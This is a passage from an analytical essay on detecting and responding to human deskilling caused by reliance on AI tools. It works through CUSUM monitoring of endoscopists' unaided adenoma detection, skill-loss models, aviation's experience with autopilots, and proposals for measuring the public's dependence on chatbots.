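Trainees who do get hired may learn well with AI, as the young endoscopists studied by Orzeszko and colleagues seem to have done with computer-aided detection (CADe). But only three of them trained with the software, and they also had a conventional course and at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The result suggests that CADe can be part of good training, but a hospital would still have to provide the course and the supervised practice.

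### A race against the time left

Whether anyone can catch a decline in time depends on three durations:

$$\text{detection delay} + \text{response time} < \text{time left}$$

The detection delay runs from the start of the decline until somebody has good reason to act. The response time runs from the alarm until the decline stops, and includes checking that the alarm is real, agreeing what to do and arranging practice. The time left runs from the start of the decline until the loss becomes practically irreversible. An organisation can shorten the detection delay and response time by preparing, and can sometimes extend the time left, for example by persuading an experienced teacher to retire later.

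### How long until an alarm?

Statisticians have studied detection delay for decades, mostly in factories. One of their tools is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up evidence of a change case by case. In endoscopy, the chart would keep a running score for unaided colonoscopies. The score rises a little whenever the doctor finds no adenoma and falls by more whenever the doctor finds one. It can never go below zero, so a good year cannot offset a later decline. An alarm is triggered when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

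*Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) compared CUSUM with three other charts, all set to give a false alarm about once in 10,000 patients. When the rate of an event fell from 10% of patients to 5%, CUSUM gave an alarm after an average of 270 patients, and the others after 500 to 690. Hospitals seldom use such methods. The paper cites a review of 1,488 charts given to the boards of 30 English hospitals, which found that only 6% of the charts showed how much variation to expect from chance.

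Suppose the adenoma detection rate (ADR) falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, as it did in Poland. The score after colonoscopy number *i* is

$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + w_i)$$

The weight *w* is the logarithm of how much likelier the result would be at the lower rate than at the higher one. A colonoscopy without an adenoma adds ln(0.776/0.716), or 0.080. One with an adenoma adds ln(0.224/0.284), which is −0.237. At the old detection rate the weights average −0.0098, so the score keeps returning to zero. At the new rate they average +0.0093, so the score tends to climb. For an alarm threshold *h* of 4, the standard approximation gives

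$$N_{\text{alarm}} \approx \frac{h + e^{-h} - 1}{0.0093} \approx 325, \qquad N_{\text{false}} \approx \frac{e^{h} - h - 1}{0.0098} \approx 5{,}000$$

The chart would take about 325 procedures to detect the fall, and would give a false alarm about once in 5,000 procedures if nothing had changed. The four Polish centres did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the three months after CADe arrived, so a chart of their combined results would detect the fall in under two months. The average doctor did about 11 unaided colonoscopies a month, so a chart for one doctor would take over two years.

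The pooled chart would give a false alarm about every two years. Separate charts for each of the 19 doctors would together give false alarms about as often. Raising the threshold to 5 would make the average time between false alarms nearly three times as long, but it would also increase the average delay to about 430 procedures.

These delays apply if the whole fall happens at once. If the rate fell evenly over two years, the pooled chart would typically take most of a year to give an alarm, because for many months the doctors' results would still be closer to the old rate than the new one. Smaller falls also take much longer to detect. For a fall of two percentage points, a chart designed for a change of that size, with the same rate of false alarms, would need about 1,200 procedures, which would take the pooled centres about six months and one doctor about nine years.

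Reliance on AI also reduces the data available on unaided performance. Nearly half of the Polish centres' colonoscopies were unaided in the months after CADe arrived. If only a tenth had been unaided, the pooled chart would have taken seven months to detect the full six-point fall. A unit that always used CADe would have no data for the chart.

Statisticians cannot identify the cause from an alarm alone. The suspension of screening in Poland could have set one off by changing which patients came. Seasonal variation, which Sánchez lists as a possible explanation, could also have done so. Statisticians can adjust the weights for each patient's risk, but only for differences that the hospital has recorded.

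Suppose that the last person able to teach unaided searching will retire in five years, and that a hospital needs a year to respond to an alarm. Monitoring the pooled centres would leave plenty of time to respond, even to a gradual fall or one of two points. Monitoring a single doctor would leave enough time if the fall were sudden and large, but not if it were two points. Hospitals may therefore need to share data to act in time. In most other occupations, nobody measures unaided performance, so a fall could go undetected indefinitely.

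### A simple model of skill and reliance

How much time is left depends on how a whole profession loses and regains skill. The following model is the author's own illustration, with invented values:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = g(1-u)\,S(1-S) - dS$$

*S* is the share of people in the profession who are skilled, and *u* is the share of the work they give to AI. The first term represents learning, which requires skilled people to teach (*S*), unskilled people to learn (1 − *S*) and unaided work to practise on (1 − *u*). The second represents retirement and forgetting. The learning rate *g* is 0.5 a year and the loss rate *d* is 0.1 a year.

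If *u* stays constant and below 1 − *d*/*g*, the skilled share settles at

$$S^* = 1 - \frac{d}{g(1-u)}$$

The table shows results for several levels of reliance. Recovery time is how long the profession takes to undo about two-thirds of a small disturbance, such as a year when unusually many experts retire.

| Work given to AI | Share skilled in the long run | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2.5 years |
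| 50% | 60% | 6.7 years |
| 70% | 33% | 20 years |
| 75% | 20% | 40 years |
| 80% or more | 0% | No recovery |

As reliance on AI rises from zero to 50%, the skilled share of the profession falls by 20 percentage points to 60%, and it reaches zero at 80% reliance. If hiring fewer trainees lowered *g* from 0.5 to 0.4, the skilled share at 50% reliance would settle at 50% instead of 60%, and skill would die out at 75% reliance or more.

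Recovery is slow when few teachers remain. If only 1% of the profession were skilled and everyone stopped using AI, the skilled share would take about 11 years to reach 40%. Starting from 10%, it would take about five years.

The time left to act therefore depends on how long society is willing to wait for skills to be rebuilt. Suppose a country needs 40% of the profession to be skilled and would accept five years of rebuilding. It could recover in time if the skilled share was still above about 10%. If AI took over all the work tomorrow, the share would take 21 years to fall from 80% to that level. A country willing to wait only two years would have to act before the share fell below 25%, which would happen after about 12 years.

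*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a similar learning equation but adds a small capacity for relearning even when nobody is skilled, representing things such as manuals and training programmes. In the simulations, recovery took 2.8 times as long when this capacity was very small as when it was large. The paper describes dependence as "practically irreversible" when little of this capacity remains. Good records and a surviving training programme might therefore greatly help a profession recover, even after it had lost most of its experts.

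Park and colleagues' attempts to estimate the model's parameters from real data are less convincing. They estimated the rate at which endoscopists forget from the Polish study alone, treating the whole fall in detection as lost skill. Almost any model can be fitted to a single before-and-after comparison, so the comparison cannot show that this model is right. They acknowledge that the evidence does not yet support their predictions of thresholds and irreversibility, which they call hypotheses.

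### When losing skill leads to more reliance

In the illustrative model so far, people choose how much to rely on AI without considering their own skill. In practice, someone who has become worse at a task has more reason to hand it over. Suppose that the share of work given to AI equals the share of people who are unskilled, so that *u* = 1 − *S*. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = gS^2(1-S) - dS$$

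The profession now has two stable states. If more than about 28% of its members are skilled, the share settles at about 72%. If fewer are, there is too little practice and teaching to replace the people who leave, so reliance rises further and the skill dies out. Two professions that started at 30% and 25% would look almost identical at first, but the first would settle at about 72% and the second would lose the skill.

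Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove a similar result for one person. If the person always gives the same share of tasks to AI, their skill settles at a single level. If they rely on AI more whenever it outperforms them, they settle into either high skill with little reliance or low skill with heavy reliance. The second outcome is especially likely for beginners, because even modest reliance can interrupt their learning, and better AI also makes it more likely.

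Loss of skill does not always produce two stable states. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce it, because it becomes more alike. If this effect is strong enough, people return to working unaided before their skills disappear. The effect is more likely to protect the skills of novelists than those of endoscopists, because a diagnosis does not lose value when it resembles other diagnoses.

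Where lost skill does outweigh this effect, the change is hard to undo. In the simplest version of the model by Frigerio and colleagues, fully skilled unaided work has a value of 1. Most people keep working unaided until the basic value of AI help rises to about 0.93, then switch to AI and do not switch back until that value falls to about 0.33. A tax or fee that would have discouraged people from starting to rely on AI might therefore be far too small to make them stop.

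That version exaggerates the danger because it treats unaided workers as no more skilled than the population average. In a fuller version, people who keep practising stay skilled and so have less reason to stop. Society may then divide into experts and people who depend on AI. Such a society would recover more easily, provided the experts were willing to teach.

These models show how two stable states could arise, but nobody has yet observed such states in a profession. A few months of using CADe clearly did not trap the experienced Norwegian endoscopists.

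### Would the system slow down first?

Ecologists have looked for a way to tell that a system is close to a tipping point without knowing exactly where that point is. In 2009, Marten Scheffer and colleagues drew attention to critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches certain kinds of tipping point. The effects of one disturbance then last until the next, so successive measurements resemble each other more closely and the system strays further from its average. Analysts look for both changes over time. Park and colleagues suggest monitoring measures of skill for the same changes.

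Early detection has sometimes worked. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake in Wisconsin until its food web changed abruptly. They saw both signs beforehand, but they knew that a change was coming.

Results from other lakes have been less encouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested a range of warning methods on plankton records from nine lakes. Most of the methods did no better than chance, partly because few of the abrupt changes were of the kind that slowing down is expected to precede.

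Honeybee colonies are a closer comparison. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied models in which a colony shrinks smoothly to zero as more of its foraging bees die. This decline has the same mathematical form as the loss of skill in the illustrative model with constant reliance. Slowing down should occur in such a case, and they found signs of it in temperature records from real hives, but these signs did little to distinguish the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature was slightly more informative, though still a weak guide.

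That result is a reason to track how well doctors detect polyps rather than subtle changes in how their results fluctuate. Hive temperature is also only loosely related to colony strength, just as a doctor's detection rate with CADe switched on is only loosely related to the doctor's own skill.

False alarms are a problem here too. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) argues that people who propose warning signals hardly ever estimate how often the signals will be wrong. Users of a CUSUM chart, by contrast, can estimate this before they begin.

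Warning signs of a tipping point are harder to detect in systems that respond slowly. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) simulated systems as they approached a tipping point. The signs of slowing down were statistically clear in about nine runs out of ten when the system responded quickly, but in only about four out of ten when it responded at a fifth of that speed, even though each run supplied 2,500 measurements. The signs were also harder to detect when outside conditions changed quickly. A profession that takes decades to replace its members and adopts AI within a few years has both disadvantages. Even with monthly measurements, collecting 2,500 would take more than 200 years.

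Suppose that in the illustrative model, the share of work given to AI rises by 10 percentage points a year. After seven years it reaches 70%, where the recovery time is 20 years. Nobody could measure that recovery in time, because a year later the share reaches 80%, the level at which skill eventually dies out. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in some systems with several interacting parts, the usual warning signs appear only very close to the tipping point, which would leave even less time.

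The level of skill would give little warning either. When reliance reached 80%, about 64% of the profession would still be skilled, because most people who trained before AI would not yet have retired. But the amount of unaided work would have fallen every year. Reliance and the number of trainees are therefore better leading indicators than skill, at least in a profession where people keep their skills for a long time. There would still be time to act, because even if AI then took over all the work, the skilled share would take another 19 years to fall below 10%.

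### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a more general form of this problem. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can predict its effects on society. By the time those effects are clear, the technology may be too deeply embedded in social and economic life to control easily. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early knowledge is poor partly because the technology is still changing and some effects appear only once people use it widely.

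CADe fits this description. Nobody could measure its long-term effect on doctors before hospitals started using it. Once every hospital has built its schedule around it, researchers may be able to measure the effect but find that nobody is willing to switch the software off.

Collingridge argued for keeping decisions easy to correct, rather than relying on better prediction, so that people can change course when they learn they were wrong. A hospital could do this by having staff do some work unaided from the start, retaining people who can teach that work, and avoiding contracts that make it costly to leave a vendor. In the illustrative model with constant reliance, skill survives as long as people do more than 20% of the work unaided. That figure depends on the invented values of *g* and *d*, so a real profession would have to find its own.

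Simulations by Park and colleagues suggest that a small amount of practice might not be enough to preserve skills. When AI was 90% as capable as a fully skilled person, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks unaided raised long-run human capability from 0.16 to 0.31, on a scale where 1 is full skill. This was a 92% increase, but people still lost most of their ability.

Deskilling is easier to foresee than many other harms because older technologies provide a guide. Park and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator already recommends that pilots do more manual flying when their workload is low. Hospitals can learn from aviation's experience with autopilots without waiting for a generation of endoscopists to lose their skill.

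Late control is sometimes possible. The manufacturer of rofecoxib withdrew it after years on the market, and patients could turn to other painkillers. The Norwegian clinics studied by Pedersen and colleagues stopped using CADe, and their doctors could still find polyps themselves. Deskilling is harder to reverse because people lose the skills they would need to fall back on.

Preserving that alternative puts patients at risk, because a doctor practising unaided may miss adenomas that CADe would have marked. If doctors turned out not to lose skill, patients would have borne that risk for nothing. A hospital unsure whether to accept it could begin with precautions that put no patient at risk, such as testing doctors on recorded examinations and sharing the results with other hospitals. Both would shorten the detection delay.

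## What can each approach do that the other cannot, and can they be combined?

The table compares hazard analysis and surveillance on six questions that matter for any slow harm.

| Question | Hazard analysis (STPA) | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| What must people know beforehand? | What they want to protect and how the system works | What to count, in whom, and compared with whom |
| Can an unforeseen harm come to light? | Only if analysts think of it as they trace who controls what | Only if somebody already records the outcome it affects |
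| Can people estimate its size and cause? | No size, and causes only as possible scenarios | Size, and also cause if there is a good comparison group |
| How soon does a warning come? | Before anyone installs the system | Months or years after the decline begins |
| Who learns that they must act? | A named controller | Whoever reads the figures |
| What if nobody is in charge? | Analysts can identify the gap but cannot fill it | Counting can continue, but perhaps nobody can act on an alarm |

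Surveillance can find harms that nobody expected, but only among recorded outcomes. Health records could reveal the danger of rofecoxib but not a decline in the skill of doctors who use computer-aided detection (CADe), so a hazard analysis has to come first, to identify which figure the hospital should collect. Collecting more figures of every kind is a poor substitute. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) reports that NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 measurements a month just before it lost the shuttle Columbia, and that none of them helped predict the loss.

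Hazard analysts can also miss slow harms. Leveson notes that people who try to imagine what might go wrong tend to think of simple, dramatic events and overlook causes that build up gradually. A team analysing CADe might list a software crash and never think of deskilling. If hospitals also counted the cancers that appear within a few years of a clear colonoscopy, they might eventually discover the omission, but by then doctors' skills would have been declining for years.

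A hazard analysis gives an early warning, but only data from working doctors can show a manager whether practice sessions are worth the lost appointments. Someone must also act on the data. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, an audit of the plant found most of the unsafe practices that led directly to it, but the company never made sure that anyone corrected them.

One advantage of surveillance is that it can work when nobody is in charge, and its findings can help lead someone to take charge. Doll and Hill could study smoking although nobody controlled the nation's smoking habits, and their evidence helped persuade governments to take some control. But this took many years, and the harm was death from lung cancer, which everyone agreed was bad.

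### What pilots lost to the autopilot

Aviation has dealt with slow skill loss for longer than medicine has. Officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration estimate that airline pilots use automated systems 90% of the time. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for their licence, although most had said they regularly flew by hand.

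In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues distinguished hand-eye skills from the thinking that flying requires. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different kinds of automation turned off. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and handle the controls, though only two of them ever practised with the autopilot and the steering-guidance display both turned off.

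The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 avoided significant errors, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then blocked the simulated airspeed sensors. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

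Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the ability to do its work themselves. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and inattentive people may navigate badly whether or not they have used automation. The pilots also took the test only once, so nobody knows how well they had flown earlier in their careers.

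*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Casner and colleagues may have found that hand-eye skills survive because they counted only large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, whereas *Flying the Needles* measured pilots' average deviation. Pilots may therefore lose precision long before they become dangerous.

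If endoscopy is similar, doctors who rely on CADe will still steer the endoscope well but get worse at noticing polyps and deciding where to look.

### What the accidents added

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot at the controls had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. In July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 hit a seawall on its approach to San Francisco. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, found that the airline's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and that the pilot was experienced but "lacked critical flying skills". Outside a simulator, he had never made a visual approach without radio guidance on his descent path. In a letter, the NTSB (2014) asked the airline to provide more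 manual flying in training and on ordinary flights.

In both accidents the pilots may never have had the skill, so the accidents are weak evidence that automation erodes skills pilots once had. But the accidents influenced the rules more than the monitoring data did. In January 2013, before the Asiana crash, the FAA had already found an increase in manual handling errors in data that included normal flights. It responded with a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), which only encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand. Later that year it issued a binding rule that required simulator training in stalls, false airspeed readings, and arrivals and departures flown by hand, and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply. Scovel (2019), in *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*, traces these requirements to accident investigations and the NTSB's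 recommendations.

An endoscopy unit cannot expect an event like a plane crash to prompt a binding rule. The aviation precedent suggests that hospitals relying on monitoring alone would get advice rather than binding rules.

### Did the practice requirements work?

*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016) found that the FAA had not checked whether its 2013 alert had led to more manual flying. Of the nine randomly selected airlines that auditors visited, two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions, and only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

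Evidence that the binding rule improved pilots' skills is hard to find. Accident counts are little help because US passenger airlines had no accident deaths for more than nine years before April 2018, when an engine failure killed a passenger. The pandemic disrupted flying a year after the compliance deadline, which would confound any simple comparison of pilots before and after the deadline. *Flying the Needles* gives good reason to think that practice improves aircraft handling. The evidence is less encouraging for thinking skills. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

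No one seems to know how much practice is enough, either. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is also voluntary, encourages pilots to fly some whole departures and arrivals by hand, but advises airlines against quotas such as ten hours a month unless they have scientific evidence for the number. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) is more cautious about practice with passengers aboard. It asks airlines to assess carefully when to allow this practice, and to use flight data to track whether it makes flying less precise. Switching CADe off during a real colonoscopy involves the same trade-off between practice and safety.

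Four features of aviation helped people find the problem and respond to it, though each had limits.

- **Licences.** Regulators know who the pilots are and can make them take regular tests. But one examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during those tests.
- **Simulators.** Researchers and trainers can stage a failure without endangering anyone. The FAA warns, however, that familiar exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill.
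- **Flight data.** Aircraft record how pilots fly on ordinary days, so nobody has to wait for an accident. But Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade report on a survey of just over 20 airlines, describes pilots who avoid flying by hand for fear that the monitoring will flag their mistakes.
- **A regulator.** The FAA could make training compulsory, and outside auditors could check whether the FAA had followed up its own advice.

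Endoscopists have medical licences, and logs from computer-aided detection (CADe) software could be used the way airlines use flight data. But hospitals do not routinely test how well endoscopists perform without the software, and no regulator has a clear duty to find out.

### A combined procedure for the endoscopy unit

Leveson's method already connects hazard analysis to measurement. The Flight Safety Foundation (2018) condenses it for aviation into four steps: identify vulnerabilities, identify existing controls and the assumptions behind them, develop indicators, and plan future actions. Epidemiologists and statisticians can add a denominator, a comparison group and a known rate of false alarms. The combined procedure for the endoscopy unit might run as follows.

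1. **Constraint and assumption.** The hazard analysis requires doctors to find adenomas in at least 25% of patients without CADe. The unit assumes that its practice sessions will keep them above that floor.
2. **Indicator.** If the assumption is wrong, the unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR) will fall, so that is what the unit measures.
3. **Measurement.** The unit switches CADe off on randomly chosen days, fixed in advance. It pools the results with those of other hospitals and compares them with results from before CADe.
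4. **Threshold and action.** When the pooled CUSUM chart gives an alarm, the head of each unit has four weeks to check whether the patients or the cameras have changed. If neither explains the fall, the head must schedule more supervised practice, and the hospital's medical director must confirm that it has taken place.

Only the medical director should be able to change the alarm threshold. At Bhopal, when someone switched off the refrigeration, the plant raised its temperature alarm's threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. A head of unit with a long waiting list might similarly be tempted to make a detection alarm less sensitive.

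The chart also makes up for a weakness of the floor, because it can detect a decline among doctors who are still above 25%.

### The cost to patients

Suppose four hospitals each do 3,000 colonoscopies a year and switch CADe off for a tenth of them. The 1,200 unaided procedures would let them detect a six-point fall in the ADR in just over three months, and a two-point fall in about a year. If CADe adds three to eight points to the ADR, as the Polish study and the randomised trials suggest, between 36 and 96 patients a year would go home with an adenoma that the software would have helped find. Most adenomas are small and many would never become cancer, but the patients would get no benefit from taking that risk.

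The harm this monitoring guards against could be smaller than its cost. If CADe were otherwise unavailable for only 1% of the 12,000 colonoscopies, a two-point loss of unaided skill would affect two or three patients a year. Monitoring on this scale therefore makes sense only as insurance against a larger harm. If the vendor withdrew CADe for three months, a two-point loss would mean about 60 more missed adenomas, and a six-point loss about 180. The harm would also be larger if doctors had stopped catching the polyps that CADe misses, because that would affect patients every day.

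Simulated tests would provide much of the same information at no risk to patients. Suppose the hospitals' 40 doctors each looked for 100 polyps in recorded examinations every six months. If they usually spotted 80%, chance alone would rarely change their combined score by more than two percentage points between rounds, provided the recordings were equally difficult. The tests could also include failures that nobody could ethically stage on a patient, such as CADe running but not marking a flat polyp, or boxing a harmless fold. That would show how far doctors depend on the boxes, much as Casner and colleagues learned how pilots coped without warnings.

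If the hospitals relied mainly on recordings, they could switch CADe off for 2% of real colonoscopies instead of 10%. The number of adenomas missed as a result would fall to between 7 and 19 a year. With only 240 unaided procedures, the measured ADR could easily be five points too high or too low, so these procedures could reveal only a large mismatch between test scores and real performance. They would also give doctors much less practice. Doctors could make up some of the difference by practising on a model of the bowel, but the hospitals would have to find out whether skill gained on a model carries over to patients.

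### The public's dependence on chatbots

The same procedure could in principle apply to people who use chatbots to write, calculate and decide what to believe. The loss would be that people come to harm because they cannot recognise a wrong answer or manage when the chatbot is unavailable. The constraint would be that adults must be able to do certain things well enough without a chatbot.

The procedure breaks down when somebody has to decide which abilities people should keep, and how well they should perform them. Endoscopists have a reason to set a minimum skill level because poor skills lead to missed cancers. Few people would mind if adults could no longer write a formal letter unaided, but many would mind if they could no longer judge a medical claim. A parliament could agree on a short list of abilities, perhaps with advice from a randomly chosen panel of citizens. The objections are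 that adults are entitled to give up skills they do not value, and that officials may define good judgement as agreeing with them. A list restricted to tasks with a clear right answer, such as working out a dose from a medicine label, would be harder to abuse, but it would leave out the judgement that voters need.

The next obstacle is that no registry records how well people who use chatbots manage without them. A national statistics office could test a random sample of adults every year. It would need about 8,400 people in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 70% to 68%, which most rich countries could afford. But the office could not easily tell whether chatbots caused the fall, because schooling, phone use and the age of the population change too.

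Linking people's scores to their chatbot records would help establish the cause. It would also create a database of what people ask in private, which a government could misuse or a hacker could steal. Researchers could ask for volunteers instead, but volunteers may not resemble everyone else, especially in a study of dependence. Such a study would have to ask people to go without chatbots for weeks, and those who agreed would probably be the least dependent.

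Even if there were a clear alarm, it would not be obvious who should respond, since nobody controls how the public uses chatbots. Developers could make their products give hints before answers, as the guided tutor did in the Turkish school. But a company that did this alone would probably lose users to its competitors, and many adults would resent a company deciding when they should think for themselves. A regulator could remove the competitive problem by imposing the same rule on every company, but it would then have power over how chatbots answer millions of people, which a government could use to influence opinion. A general rule would also hurt people who need direct answers, such as those whose disability makes writing difficult.

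Schools are the exception because they already have agreed standards, exam records and a head teacher who can change how pupils work. They could use the procedure almost as the endoscopy unit would. But their authority ends when pupils leave, and most chatbot users are adults.

For adults, a country could divide the power. Parliament would set the floor, an independent statistics office would measure ability and publish the results, and a regulator would act only within limits that courts could enforce. This would make the power harder to abuse but would slow the response. The statistics office could start before the rest was settled, because a voluntary survey restricts nobody's use of chatbots and could show whether ability is declining seriously enough to justify a regulator.
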